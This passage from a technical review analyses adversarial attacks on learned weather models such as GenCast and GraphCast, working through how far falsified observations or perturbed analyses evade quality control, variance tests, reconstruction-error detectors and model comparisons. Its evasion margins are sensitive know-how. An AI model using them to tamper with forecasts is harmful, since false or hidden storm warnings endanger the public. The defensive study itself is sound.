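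A small, coordinated change passes these checks easily. With the earlier round figures of 1 °C for the forecast error and 2 °C for the thermometer error, the expected departure is √(1² + 2²), or about 2.2 °C, so the rejection limit is about 11 °C. To move the analysis by 0.07 °C, an attacker has to falsify the reading by 0.35 °C, or 0.16 standard deviations. Doing this to every thermometer would raise the share of readings more than three standard deviations off from 27 to only 30 in 10,000.

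On these figures, even the 5 °C spike at Paris Charles de Gaulle airport would pass, at 2.2 standard deviations. People noticed it because no nearby station recorded it. Comparing neighbouring readings helps less against a compromised satellite, which supplies many of them, because the attacker can make them agree. The blocklist doesn't help much either, because it targets lasting bias or excessive noise, while the GenCast perturbations average to zero and stay far below the normal noise.

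The checks are also weaker for some instruments than for others. Scatterometers are satellite radars that measure wind over the ocean, and ECMWF does not test their winds against the short forecast at this stage. It only requires that neither the measured nor the forecast speed exceeds 35 m/s. It is stricter with winds derived from tracking clouds in satellite images, for which it cuts the usual limit to a tenth or a fifth.

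Imgrund and colleagues also argue that quality control is insufficient, because meteorologists designed its rules for natural errors. They did not test this claim, and nobody seems to have run falsified observations of this kind through an operational quality-control system.

### The variance test on the GenCast attack

Imgrund and colleagues then asked whether a stronger statistical test could find their perturbations. They treated each value in the analysis as the true value plus a natural error *n* with variance *σ_b*², to which the attacker adds a perturbation *δ* with variance *ε*². If the two are independent, their covariance is zero and the variances add:

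$$\mathrm{Var}(n+\delta) = \sigma_b^2 + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(n,\delta) + \varepsilon^2 = \sigma_b^2 + \varepsilon^2$$

An attack therefore always increases the total variance. With unlimited data, a defender who knew *σ_b* exactly would always notice. An analysis has a limited number of values, however, and chance alone can produce a small increase. The chi-square test for variance takes this into account. It adds up the squared errors,

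$$T = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{(\bar{x}_i - x_i)^2}{\sigma_b^2}$$

and raises an alarm if natural errors alone would rarely give so large a sum. Here *x̄_i* is a value in the analysis, *x_i* is the true value, and *N* is the number of values.

Several assumptions favour the defender:

- The background error accounts for all the natural noise. Real analyses also contain noise from observation errors, which would help hide an attack.
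- The variance of the background error is constant, and the defender knows it exactly.
- The defender can subtract the true state of the atmosphere, which nobody knows.

For each target, Imgrund and colleagues estimated the smallest noise increase that would produce an extreme forecast, going beyond the 0.25% cap where necessary, and then calculated the probability that the test would detect it. They did the same for AdvDM and DP-Attacker, the two older attacks from image generation and robot control.

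| False extreme | GenCast attack | DP-Attacker | AdvDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind | 3.07% | 95.04% | over 99.99% |
| Heat | 2.96% | 45.85% | 99.92% |
| Rain | 0.20% | 95.33% | over 99.99% |

The test detects the older attacks more often because they need more noise to have the same effect, so even a simple detector can rule out some inefficient attacks. Imgrund and colleagues still conclude that statistical detection is not a viable defence, because their own attack evades the test even under ideal conditions, and those conditions would not hold in practice.

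### How sensitive the test could be

The size of an analysis makes this test more sensitive than the table suggests. Without an attack, *T* has a mean of *N* and a standard deviation of √(2*N*). If an attack raises the variance by a fraction *q*, the probability of detection is approximately

$$\Phi\left(q\sqrt{N/2} - z_\alpha\right)$$

where *Φ* is again the cumulative normal distribution. The significance level *α* is the false-alarm rate that the defender accepts, and *z_α* is the matching threshold in standard deviations, such as 1.645 for 5%. For five million values, √(*N*/2) is about 1,581, so even a variance increase of 0.1% has about an even chance of detection at the 5% level.

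The result depends on what "noise increase" means. A false wind extreme needs an increase of about 0.08% on average, which could refer to any of three quantities:

| Meaning of 0.08% | Perturbation as share of background error | Detection at *α* = 5% | At 1% | At 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation's standard deviation, relative to the background error's | 0.08% | 5.0% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| Rise in total variance | 2.8% | 35% | 14% | 3.4% |
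| Rise in total standard deviation | 4.0% | 81% | 58% | 29% |

Imgrund and colleagues define their cap as a share of the background error's standard deviation, which matches the first row. Two other figures don't fit that definition. On average, DP-Attacker reaches the temperature threshold within the 0.25% cap, yet the test detects it 46% of the time. Under that definition, with a significance level of 0.2%, a perturbation would need to be about 17 times the cap to be detected half the time.

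The value of 0.07 that Ueyama and colleagues took from the original code is also evidence against the first definition. It matches a 0.25% rise in the total standard deviation, which is therefore the most likely meaning. The same rise in variance would allow a value of only 0.05.

The paper does not state the test's significance level, but the results limit how high it could be. Extra noise can only make an alarm more likely, so the test must flag manipulated analyses at least as often as clean ones. The 0.20% detection rate for precipitation therefore means the significance level was at most 0.20%. The wind result would fit a level of about 0.1% if the noise increase refers to variance, or about 0.0005% if it refers to standard deviation. Both estimates are rough because the published rates average over targets that need different amounts of noise.

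The low detection rates are partly due to a strict threshold. At the 5% level, the same ideal test would catch about 35% or 81% of average wind attacks, depending on which of the two more likely definitions is used. The stated conclusion that detection fails even under ideal conditions is therefore too strong.

A real defender would do much worse. A 1% error in estimating the normal variance would be ten times as large as the increase the test has to detect, and would cause either constant alarms or almost none. Imgrund and colleagues point out that the real variances are neither constant nor precisely known. Neighbouring errors are also correlated, so five million values provide far less evidence than five million independent ones would. If they were equivalent to only 50,000 independent values, the detection rate would fall to between 6% and 8%, barely above the 5% false-alarm rate.

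### What a pooled test overlooks

The chi-square test adds up all the squared errors regardless of where they occur, so a perturbation with an unusual pattern gets the same score as natural noise of the same total size.

A test that compares neighbouring grid points could be more sensitive than one based on the pooled variance. If background errors at adjacent points have a correlation of 0.95, the difference between them has a variance of 2 × (1 − 0.95), or 0.10, in units of *σ_b*². A perturbation that is 4% of the background error and varies independently from point to point adds 2 × 0.04², or 0.0032. This raises the variance of the differences by 3.2%, compared with 0.16% for the pooled variance. The advantage disappears if the perturbation is as smooth as the background error.

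In the extreme case, a defender who knew the perturbation's exact pattern could measure how strongly it appears in the analysis error. With five million independent errors, a perturbation 4% as large as their standard deviation would produce a signal of 0.04 × √5,000,000, or about 89 standard deviations. A detector that looked for the right combination of tiny changes would benefit from their combined effect, just as the attacker does.

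A defender would not know the pattern in advance, but a weather service can compute the model's gradients just as an attacker can. For example, it could calculate which changes would most affect the wind in each large city, then check whether the difference between the analysis and the short forecast matches any of them unusually closely. Checking 10,000 such patterns would raise the threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate only to about 4.4 standard deviations. The harder problem is that the attacker refines the perturbation over 50 steps, so it may not closely resemble the gradient the defender calculates. Nobody appears to have tried this kind of detector on a weather model.

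In the version presented at CCS, Imgrund and colleagues acknowledge that other noise models, more powerful tests or checks for physical inconsistencies might work better. Their experiment is good evidence against relying on total variance, but it provides little evidence about detectors that use the structure of the atmosphere.

### The detector in the cyclone study

In the November 2026 version of their study of false cyclone tracks, Deng and colleagues built a detector that does use some of this structure. Their attack, Cyc-Attack, alters the two analyses that GraphCast starts from. In the main experiment, about 65% of the false tracks they tried to produce appeared in the forecast.

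The detector rebuilds each input from the leading patterns in past data (its principal components), as a projection defence would, but uses the copy only for comparison. A large difference between the two raises the alarm. Deng and colleagues fitted the patterns to clean inputs from a set of 285 cyclones between 2019 and 2025, after removing any within seven days of the ten storms in the test. They treated 11 variables separately and kept enough patterns to explain 95% of each one's variance. The anomaly score is

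$$S = \sum_{v=1}^{11} w_v S_v, \qquad S_v = \frac{1}{|C_v|}\sum_{k \in C_v} \frac{e_k}{m_k}$$

Here *C_v* is the set of levels for variable *v*, *e_k* is the squared reconstruction error at level *k*, and *m_k* is the average of that error for clean inputs not used in the fit. A score of 1 therefore means the input is about as hard to reconstruct as a typical clean one. The first version gives every variable the same weight *w_v* and sets its alarm thresholds at the 95th, 98th and 99th percentiles of clean scores, which correspond to false-alarm rates of about 5%, 2% and 1%.

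This detector caught every input from ALA, an older attack whose inputs had an average score of 165. Cyc-Attack made much smaller changes, raising the average score for the ten storms from 0.83 to 1.12, just below the 95th-percentile threshold of 1.156.

Deng and colleagues then used known Cyc-Attack inputs to give more weight to the variables that revealed the attack best:

$$a_v = \frac{\max(\overline{\Delta S}_v, 0)}{\sigma_v}, \qquad w_v = \frac{0.5}{11} + 0.5\,\frac{a_v}{\sum_j a_j}$$

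The numerator of *a_v* is the average amount by which the attack raises the score for variable *v*, and *σ_v* is how much that score normally varies. Half of the total weight is split equally among the variables, which limits how closely the detector can fit a few examples. The weights were learned from nine storms and tested on the tenth, with each storm held out in turn. The ranges in the table are exact 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published counts.

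| Threshold (percentile) | Equal weights | Weights learned from attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 95th | 30% (7–65%) | 80% (44–97%) |
| 98th | 10% (0.3–45%) | 70% (35–93%) |
| 99th | 0% (0–31%) | 0% (0–31%) |

Ten storms are too few to estimate detection rates precisely, but the improvement from reweighting is probably real, since detected attacks rose from three to eight at the first threshold and from one to seven at the second. If every attack detected with the old weights was also detected with the new ones, an exact paired test gives *p*-values of 0.06 and 0.03.

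The drop from 70% to zero between the last two thresholds may be due to the small number of clean cases used to set them. There were at most 285, so the 99th percentile depends on the two or three highest scores. A few unusual but genuine weather states could have raised it above the score of every attack.

The reweighted detector raised no false alarms on the ten clean inputs, but this is weak evidence of a low false-alarm rate. If the true rate were 26%, ten clean inputs would still produce no alarms about 5% of the time. At the 5% rate that the 95th-percentile threshold should give, the probability of no alarms would be 60%. The clean cases also all begin when a cyclone has just formed, so they provide little evidence about the false-alarm rate when a mature hurricane is approaching land.

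The learned weights may also work only against Cyc-Attack, because every training example came from that attack and the attacker did not design the perturbations to evade either detector.

### Why the two studies give different results

The detector that had better results against Cyc-Attack might still miss the GenCast perturbation. Cyc-Attack can change an individual value by up to three standard deviations of the variable, whereas the GenCast perturbation is limited to a small fraction of the background error, which is much smaller than that standard deviation.

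The detector's patterns leave at least 5% of the variance unexplained, which corresponds to an error of about 0.22 standard deviations. If one standard deviation of temperature is 21 °C, a perturbation of 0.07 °C is about 0.0033 standard deviations. The score uses squared errors, so this perturbation would raise its temperature part by only (0.0033/0.22)², or about 0.02%. Even if the detector standardised temperature locally, with a standard deviation of 5 °C, the increase would be about 0.4%. The score of a typical clean input would have to rise by about 16% to reach the lowest alarm threshold.

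Cyc-Attack is easier to detect, in at least one respect, than Deng and colleagues suggest. They report that the altered geopotential, which measures the height of pressure surfaces, slightly exceeds the range in their clean data. The highest altered value is about 430 m above the clean maximum at 500 hPa and about 770 m above it at 300 hPa. A simple upper limit would have caught at least one of these inputs. As Deng and colleagues point out, an attacker could probably stay under such a limit by making smaller changes, although the attack might then lose some of its effect.

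### Checks on physical consistency

A range limit looks at one variable at a time, but physical laws also connect variables. For example, warm air takes up more space than cold air, so the vertical distance between two pressure surfaces depends on the temperature between them:

$$Z_2 - Z_1 = \frac{R}{g}\,\bar{T}\,\ln\frac{p_1}{p_2}$$

Here *Z₁* and *Z₂* are the heights of the surfaces at pressures *p₁* and *p₂*, *T̄* is the average temperature of the layer with a small correction for humidity, *R* is the gas constant for air, and *g* is gravity. Between 1,000 and 500 hPa, each degree of warming adds about 20 m to the layer's thickness. A 430 m increase in the height of the 500 hPa surface, with surface pressure unchanged, would require the whole layer to warm by about 21 °C. If the temperatures in the analysis don't show this warming, the analysis is physically inconsistent.

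The same check is much less useful against the GenCast attack. A change of 0.07 °C throughout the layer alters its thickness by only 1.4 m. The defender must estimate the layer's average temperature from a limited number of levels, and that estimate could easily be off by more than 0.07 °C. Imgrund and colleagues expect their attack to leave physical inconsistencies because they did not constrain it to obey physical laws, but they note that natural measurement errors also violate those laws.

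A detector could also look for the unphysical features that Ueyama and colleagues noticed in the GenCast attack, such as rain that vanished without reappearing nearby, but the team did not build one. There seems to be no published test of a physical-consistency detector against an attack on a learned weather model.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Machine-learning researchers have developed many detectors for out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike the training data. Most are designed for accidental changes, such as using a model in a new region, rather than for attacks. *phepy* (Krumbiegel, Tyree and colleagues, 2025) argues that such detectors are hard to test on real data and proposes simple artificial examples instead. One example tests whether a detector can recognise a very thin region of normal inputs in a high-dimensional space, which is similar to the problem of recognising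 realistic weather states.

One common approach uses a density model, which learns how probable each input is, and raises an alarm when the probability is low. Deng and colleagues describe their defender in these terms, but their detector measures reconstruction error and does not calculate a probability.

Past weather is a less precise reference than the latest short forecast, as it is for diffusion purification. If temperatures typically differ by 5 °C from the seasonal average but by 1 °C from the forecast, a perturbation of 0.04 °C raises the variance around the seasonal average by 0.0064% and the variance around the forecast by 0.16%.

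An unusual input is also not always one that leads to a bad forecast. Raonić, Mishra and Lanthaler (2025), in *Towards a Certificate of Trust*, address this with a diffusion model that scores the input *x* and the forecast *ŷ* together:

$$\log p(x,\hat{y}) = \log p(x) + \log p(\hat{y}\mid x)$$

The first term measures how familiar the input is, and the second measures how plausible the forecast is for that input. In fluid flow simulations, the input score alone failed completely. One group of flows received the highest input scores but had large forecast errors. The combined score followed the errors closely.

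Raonić and colleagues also trained a model on real weather data from 2016 to 2021 to predict surface humidity over South America twelve hours ahead. They tested it on 2023 data from South America, Australia and Oceania, Africa, and Asia. The combined score correctly classified 95.6% of forecasts as reliable or unreliable. A different score, based on the path the diffusion model follows from data to noise, reached 98.9%. The reported false-positive rate of 3.4% is hard to interpret because the paper uses that term for two opposite kinds of error.

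Moving a model from South America to Asia changes its inputs far more than a perturbation hidden in an otherwise correct analysis would, so these results are weak evidence about detecting attacks. Scoring input and forecast together may still be useful. If a manipulated analysis leads to a hurricane that should not develop from it, the second term could reveal the mismatch even when the input looks normal. This would work less well against an attack like the one on Cyclone Amphan, where the storm weakened plausibly. The density model would also have to assign a low probability to a forecast that the weather model produced, although both might have been trained on the same archive.

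### Looking at many analyses together

A test for distribution shift compares a recent series of inputs, rather than a single one, with past inputs, so small signs of manipulation can add up. ECMWF's monthly blocklist works somewhat like this for individual stations.

This kind of test is more likely to detect an attacker who has to keep up the manipulation over several forecasts. In the ideal variance test, a 0.08% rise in variance shifts the score for one analysis by 1.3 standard deviations. If the errors are independent from one analysis to the next, the combined shift after ten analyses is √10 times as large, or 4.0. At a 0.1% false-alarm rate, the chance of detection then rises from 3.4% to about 82%. However, if the perturbation's standard deviation is only 0.08% of the background error's, combining ten analyses barely improves detection.

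Real background errors are correlated over time because an error in one short forecast partly carries over into the next. The defender would also need to distinguish an attack from a new satellite, a software update or an unusual season. Imgrund and colleagues add that a lasting attack may also help the attacker, who could spread smaller perturbations over a longer period and let data assimilation carry their effects forward.

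### Why extreme weather causes false alarms

Detectors based on reconstruction error and those based on density models both tend to flag record-breaking storms, because such storms may be hard to reconstruct from past patterns and may have a low probability under a density model.

The same thing can happen in ordinary quality control. If the expected errors of the short forecast and a barometer are both 1 hPa, ECMWF's limit of six standard deviations is about 8.5 hPa. If the forecast places a compact storm 100 km from its true position, and the pressure changes by 10 hPa over that distance, accurate readings near the storm would differ from the forecast by more than the limit. The system would then reject the observations that could correct the forecast. A higher estimate of the forecast error near storms would reduce this problem, but it would also let larger manipulations pass the check.

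A detector's average false-alarm rate can hide frequent false alarms during severe weather. Suppose severe weather accounts for 2% of analyses and the detector wrongly flags half of those. This adds only one percentage point to the overall rate, which could still be 5%. But on a day with severe weather, a forecaster would see a false alarm half of the time. An attacker who wants to hide a real storm has to act on one of those days, when forecasters would have the most reason to dismiss an alarm.

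### How many alarms would be real

Even a fairly accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. A service that makes four analyses a day makes about 1,460 a year, so a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate would raise about 73 false alarms.

Suppose that one attack occurs every ten years, affects a single analysis, and has an 80% chance of detection, as in the reweighted Cyc-Attack test. The service would then detect 0.08 attacks a year on average. The share of alarms that are real is

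$$\frac{0.08}{0.08 + 73} \approx \frac{1}{900}$$

The rate of one attack per decade is an assumption, because nobody knows of a real attack of this kind. Deng and colleagues mention a 2014 intrusion into the computers of the US weather agency NOAA that disrupted satellite data, but disrupting data is different from secretly altering it to change a forecast.

A stricter threshold helps only a little. At the 98th percentile, false alarms fall to about 29 a year, but the detection rate also drops to 70%, so about one alarm in 420 is real. At the 99th percentile, the detector caught none of the ten attacks and would still raise about 15 false alarms a year.

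Requiring several alarms in a row would help less than it would if false alarms were independent, because an unusual weather pattern often lasts for days and would set off the detector repeatedly. With independent false alarms at a rate of 5%, three particular analyses in a row would all cause false alarms only once in 8,000 times, or about once every five or six years. Requiring three alarms would also miss any attack too short to cause them.

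The consequences of an alarm matter as much as the number of alarms. Delaying a hurricane warning 73 times a year would be unacceptable, but running an automatic second check that often might take little effort. Mahendran and colleagues recommend continuous monitoring for anomalies, and a detector with many false alarms could still help identify which forecasts need a closer look.

Under the same assumptions, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 1 in 18,000 analyses for half of the alarms to be real. A rate that low would be difficult even to measure, because forty years of analyses at four a day come to about 58,000, and the detector would raise only about three false alarms in the whole archive.

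## Comparing ensemble members, models and data sources

A weather service can look for tampering by comparing two forecasts that should agree. This only works if the tampering affects one forecast more than the other, because two runs from the same manipulated analysis can agree perfectly and both be wrong.

| Comparison | What differs | What the forecasts share |
|---|---|---|
| Members started from one analysis | Random numbers inside the model | Observations, analysis, model |
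| Members started from separate assimilations | Short earlier forecast, random changes to the observations | Underlying observations, model |
| Two learned models | Design and weights | Observations, analysis, often the training archive |
| A learned and a physics-based model | Type of model | Observations, usually the analysis |
| Forecasts with and without one data source | That source | Model, all other sources |

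### Members of one ensemble

In the GenCast experiment by Imgrund and colleagues, all five ensemble members started from the same two manipulated analyses and differed only in their internal noise. An attack has to move at least three of the five members to move their median. The attack did this because it drew new noise at each of its 50 optimisation steps, which favoured perturbations that work for almost any noise.

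Imgrund and colleagues scored the median and did not examine the spread, so the members may have disagreed more than usual. Mahendran and colleagues suggest that a large spread could at least signal low confidence, but the spread is also large whenever the weather is hard to predict. *Stochastically Perturbed Weights*, a study that builds ensembles by randomly changing a learned model's weights, notes that members sharing one analysis differ little at short lead times, so a small spread over the first day or two is normal whether or not the analysis is sound.

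For a case study of Hurricane Milton, *Stochastically Perturbed Weights* (2026) also starts each member from a different analysis, taken from ECMWF's ensemble of data assimilations. This system repeats the assimilation many times, with random changes to the observations and a separate short forecast each time. If an attacker adds *a* to the true readings *y*, the analysis for member *m* is, in the linear case,

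$$x_m = x_{b,m} + K\left(y + a + \eta_m - Hx_{b,m}\right)$$

Here *x_{b,m}* is the member's short forecast, *H* again gives the expected readings, *η_m* is the random change to the observations, and *K* is the weight given to the readings. Falsifying the readings shifts every member by the same amount, *Ka*. The spread depends only on differences between members, so *Ka* cancels and the spread of the analyses looks normal.

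Starting ensemble members from separate analyses could still weaken an attack. The random differences between analyses are much larger than the GenCast perturbation, so a perturbation tuned to one analysis may work less well from another. Nobody seems to have attacked such an ensemble, but an attacker could optimise over several analyses at once, as the GenCast attack did over internal noise.

Forecasts made before the tampering began are a more independent comparison. In the GenCast experiments, the attacker altered analyses two or two and a half days before the event, so any forecast from an earlier analysis would be unaffected. If several consecutive runs predict a cyclone reaching Bangladesh and the newest predicts no rain there, a forecaster has good reason to investigate. But genuine forecasts sometimes change abruptly too, and an attacker who starts earlier with smaller changes could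 make the shift more gradual.

### Several learned models

Mahendran and colleagues argue that using several models could restrict an attacker, because a perturbation that fools one model may not fool the others. In some cases, there may be no perturbation within natural noise that fools all of them. They did not test this idea, but a simple calculation shows what it would require.

Suppose a service runs *K* equally sensitive models, and each responds in proportion to the perturbation. Let *ρ* be the correlation between the gradients of any two models, so that *ρ* = 1 means the same changes affect both and *ρ* = 0 means their sensitivities are unrelated. The most efficient perturbation against all of them follows the average gradient. To move every forecast as far as an attack on one model would, it has to be stronger by a factor of

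$$\sqrt{\frac{K}{1+(K-1)\rho}}$$

| Correlation between gradients | Two models | Five models | Limit with very many models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41 | 2.24 | None |
| 0.25 | 1.26 | 1.58 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.15 | 1.29 | 1.41 |

As calculated earlier, the GenCast perturbation for a false wind extreme could probably be about 1.8 times as strong before reaching the assumed cap. Using four models with unrelated sensitivities would raise the required strength by more than that factor. If the models' sensitivities had a correlation of 0.5, no number of models would be enough.

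The correlation between real models is unknown, but Ueyama and colleagues measured how well perturbations made for GenCast work on GraphCast. They tested the GenCast attack and their own weather-like perturbations, and counted how many grid points with extreme rain dropped below the threshold for an extreme.

| Perturbation made for GenCast | Result | In GenCast | In GraphCast |
|---|---|---|---|
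| GenCast attack | Average reduction in rain | 95% | 48% |
| GenCast attack | Extreme points brought below the threshold | 100% | 81% |
| Strongest weather-like changes | Average reduction in rain | 85% | 56% |
| Strongest weather-like changes | Extreme points brought below the threshold | 100% | 89% |

The attack was about half as effective on GraphCast, which would correspond to a correlation of about 0.5 in the linear calculation. This estimate is rough because rainfall cannot decrease by more than 100% and the two models may differ in overall sensitivity. GenCast and GraphCast are also closely related, so other pairs of models might have less in common. But many leading learned models, including Pangu-Weather and FourCastNet, were trained on the same archive, ERA5.

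The figures also show that a service should compare amounts of rain as well as warnings. If both models originally forecast similar amounts, GraphCast would still forecast about ten times as much rain as GenCast after the attack, an obvious disagreement. But if the service checked only for extreme rain, the forecasts would agree at about four in five affected points.

Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, ran a larger test of transfer between models, though not as an attack. They adjusted the analyses for 732 start times in 2020 so that GraphCast's forecasts would match the weather that followed, then started Pangu-Weather from the same adjusted analyses. After four days, the squared error was 62% lower in GraphCast but only 21% lower in Pangu-Weather, and some Pangu-Weather forecasts became worse.

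Part of the gap may come from differences in the models' inputs. Pangu-Weather uses one atmospheric state where GraphCast uses two, and it does not use vertical wind. It also has a finer grid, so Vonich and Hakim had to interpolate. Attacks might transfer between these two models even less well than the adjustments did. Some of the adjustments probably corrected real errors in the analysis, which should help any good model, but an attack designed to produce a false forecast would not have that benefit.

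Their earlier study of a single heatwave found similar improvements in both models. The average over 732 cases was much weaker, so transfer should not be judged from a few examples.

An attacker can also select changes to the initial conditions that transfer between models. *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026) describes a method that selects such changes to separate errors in the analysis from errors in GraphCast. The method optimises an analysis for GraphCast, tests each proposed change in a ten-day Pangu-Weather forecast, and keeps only the changes that pass. An attacker could use the same procedure with a false target, and would not need the second model's gradients.

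Learned models can respond quite differently to the same data even without an attack. *An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency* (2026) reports an experiment that inserted ERA5 temperatures into long runs of four models and tracked how winds and pressure adjusted. Aurora and Prithvi WxC responded most strongly and GraphCast least. A service that treated every such difference as a sign of attack would have constant false alarms.

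### A physics-based forecast as a check

Because a physics-based model differs from a learned one in both design and training, Imgrund and colleagues consider a hybrid system in which the learned model makes the routine forecasts and a physics-based model checks any forecast of extreme weather. This would keep most of the learned model's speed, but they reject it as insufficient. If an attacker hides a real storm, the forecast shows nothing extreme, so no check takes place. Disagreement between the two models also does not prove tampering, because learned models sometimes predict extremes earlier and more accurately.

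The first objection applies only if the service runs the physics-based model selectively. Large centres can run both models every time. ECMWF runs AIFS operationally and, according to ECMWF's *Newsletter No. 184* (2025), continues to introduce new versions of its physics-based model, the IFS. Comparing the two forecasts would then catch a missing storm as readily as an invented one and require little extra computation. A smaller service that runs only a learned model could compare its forecasts with those that larger centres publish.

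The second objection is harder to answer. An alarm can be useful without proving tampering, because it can prompt a closer look. But the service still has to issue a forecast, and if it always uses the physics-based model when the two forecasts differ, it discards the better forecast whenever the learned model is right about an extreme event.

Both models also usually start from the same analysis, a problem that Imgrund and colleagues do not raise in this discussion. If the atmosphere would develop differently from the state in a false analysis than from the true state, a physics-based model will give a wrong forecast too. Even if computing such a perturbation on the physics-based model takes too long, an attacker could find one with a learned model and rely on it to work on both.

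An experiment on typhoons shows that this can work with large perturbations. Pu, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Growth Dynamic and Predictability of Tropical Cyclone*, studied which errors in the analysis most damage five-day forecasts. They used the gradients of FuXi, a learned model, to find the temperature and wind changes that most altered the forecast around each of twelve storms. This is the same kind of search as an attack, except that it had no false target. They then added these changes to the starting state of WRF, a widely used physics-based model.

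In both FuXi and WRF, deliberately chosen changes to the initial conditions affected the forecast more than random changes of the same size. The predicted track of Typhoon Chanthu shifted by more than 1,400 km after five days in both models, so a service comparing the two forecasts might have found little sign of the manipulation.

These changes were about as large as the normal error of an analysis, and therefore much larger than the GenCast perturbation. Pu and colleagues also filtered the gradient to remove patterns smaller than about 200 km, which probably helped the changes transfer. When the changes had a quarter of the energy, and so about half the strength, the shift in FuXi fell below 400 km. The GenCast attack may well transfer less, but nobody appears to have tested it on a physics-based model. The typhoon result shows that agreement with a physics-based forecast cannot rule out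 tampering.

### How much disagreement is normal

An alarm rule must specify a quantity, a place, a lead time and the largest difference that counts as normal. For the twelve typhoons, the average five-day track error was 272 km for FuXi, 364 km for WRF and 382 km for ECMWF's operational IFS forecasts. These errors roughly indicate how large an alarm threshold for cyclone tracks would have to be.

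Suppose the position errors of two forecasts follow a normal distribution, with the same scatter in every direction. If their average sizes are *m₁* and *m₂* and their correlation is *ρ*, the average distance between the forecast positions is

$$\bar{d} = \sqrt{m_1^2 + m_2^2 - 2\rho\, m_1 m_2}$$

and a share *α* of untampered forecasts will be further apart than

$$d_\alpha = \bar{d}\,\sqrt{\frac{4\ln(1/\alpha)}{\pi}}$$

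For FuXi and the IFS, this gives the following thresholds:

| Correlation between errors | Average separation | 5% false-alarm rate | 1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 470 km | 920 km | 1,140 km |
| 0.5 | 340 km | 670 km | 820 km |

If an attack shifted FuXi's track by 1,400 km and left the IFS forecast unchanged, the 5% threshold would detect it more than 90% of the time. A 400 km shift, which is easily enough to move a hurricane warning away from the city that needs it, would trigger an alarm only about 15% of the time, or 24% if the errors have a correlation of 0.5.

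The true thresholds could be even wider. Track errors stayed below 200 km throughout in eight of the twelve cases, so a few poor forecasts account for much of the averages, and large disagreements are probably more common than a normal distribution implies. Forecasts usually agree better at two days, the lead time of the main GenCast experiment, so the threshold could be tighter there.

A service can avoid assuming a particular distribution by using a physics-based ensemble. If the learned forecast behaves like one more member of an ensemble of *M* forecasts, the chance that it is higher or lower than all of them is

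$$\frac{2}{M+1}$$

This is 3.9% with 50 members and 33% with five. A rule that raises an alarm when the learned forecast falls outside the ensemble's range would flag both a hurricane-force wind that appears in no member and calm weather where every member shows a storm. But if some members already miss the storm, an attacker could remove it from the learned forecast without leaving the range.

The 3.9% false alarm rate applies to one quantity at one place and time, so checking many cities would produce many more alarms. Real ensembles also have biases, and a learned model may differ from them systematically, so a service would have to measure the actual rate on several years of untampered forecasts. It would also have to measure the rate separately for severe weather, when models tend to disagree more.

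### Withholding a data source

All the comparisons so far leave the falsified observations in at least one shared input. A service can remove them by repeating the data assimilation without a particular satellite or instrument and comparing the resulting forecasts:

$$D_s = F(x_a) - F(x_{a,-s})$$

Here *x_a* is the normal analysis, *x_{a,−s}* is the analysis without source *s*, and *F* is the forecast model. If all the falsified readings came from *s*, the forecast from *x_{a,−s}* is clean and *D_s* contains the full effect of the attack. If the attacker spreads the perturbation evenly over *n* sources, withholding one removes about 1/*n* of it. The service would then have to withhold several sources together, for example all the satellites run by one country.

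Weather centres already make this kind of comparison in data-denial experiments, also called observing-system experiments, to measure how much each type of observation contributes to forecasts. The ECMWF study *A comparison of observing system experiments* withheld four groups of data in turn: all conventional measurements, such as those from balloons and surface stations; all microwave satellite data; all infrared satellite data; and measurements based on the bending of navigation-satellite signals. The IFS and AIFS were started from the same analyses, and forecasts from both models became significantly worse.

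One satellite usually matters much less than a whole group. The European Space Agency's *Arctic Weather satellite improves wind forecasts* (2025) describes a six-month ECMWF trial in which data from this small satellite reduced errors in wind forecasts one and three days ahead. *FuXiWeather2* (2026) reports that, with learned assimilation, leaving out any satellite instrument generally increased analysis error.

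These experiments measure average accuracy over many forecasts, but an alarm threshold depends on how much individual forecasts change. A rough calculation suggests that the GenCast attack would stand out for temperature. If leaving out one satellite changes the local analysis by 0.2 °C, and the variance of this difference doubles daily, the forecasts would differ by about 0.4 °C after two days. At full strength, the attack changed the forecast temperature by 24.6 °C on average. Rain and wind are less predictable because a small shift in a storm's position can greatly change them at a given location. Nobody seems to have tried using data denial to detect a deliberate attack on a weather model.

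The main obstacle is the amount of computing required. ECMWF's *From space to forecast* (2026) reports that the centre makes about 60 million observations a day available to its forecasting system, mostly from around 90 satellite instruments. Withholding each instrument separately would take about 90 extra assimilations every time. Withholding whole satellites would take fewer, since one satellite can carry several instruments, and would better match an attacker who controls a satellite.

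Withholding a source from only the latest analysis is also not enough if the tampering has gone on for some time, because the short forecast that the analysis starts from already contains the effect of earlier false readings. For each source, a service would have to keep a separate chain of analyses and short forecasts running without it, as researchers do in data-denial experiments.

Coarser grids would reduce the computation this takes. The Arctic Weather Satellite trial used a grid spacing of 27 km, compared with about 9 km for ECMWF's operational forecasts. A grid three times as coarse has a ninth as many columns and allows time steps about three times as long, so a forecast takes roughly 1/27 of the computation. Ninety forecasts at 27 km would take a little over three times as much computation as one at 9 km. The reduction for the whole assimilation would be smaller, because ECMWF already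 does much of it on coarser grids. *Drifting buoys data denial studies and impact of field campaign data*, a presentation by Lindskog, Lavers and colleagues (2026), shows four successive rounds of fitting to the observations, each on a finer grid than the last.

Their presentation also covers forecast sensitivity to observations, a method that uses gradients to estimate how much each observation affects a short forecast without repeating the assimilation. A service could use it to find the few satellites that most influenced a suspicious forecast and withhold only their data. Learned assimilation may reduce the computation further, and a model that forecasts directly from observations could run again without one source. But an attacker could also compute gradients through either system.

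Running one additional analysis with only the sources the service trusts would take less computation. Imgrund and colleagues recommend using only trusted data for safety-critical purposes such as military and space operations, though they acknowledge that this may reduce accuracy. If the service uses the trusted-data forecast only for comparison, its main forecast can still use all the observations. However, leaving out a large share of the data would make the two forecasts differ more on ordinary days, so the alarm threshold would have to be higher. The trusted sources could also be compromised without anyone noticing.

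A forecasting service can quickly stop using a data source it suspects. On 3 March 2025, ECMWF made an emergency decision to block data from CrIS, an infrared instrument on the NOAA-21 satellite, because the data's quality had deteriorated. It started using the data again on 26 March.

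## Measuring lost skill and resistance to adaptive attackers

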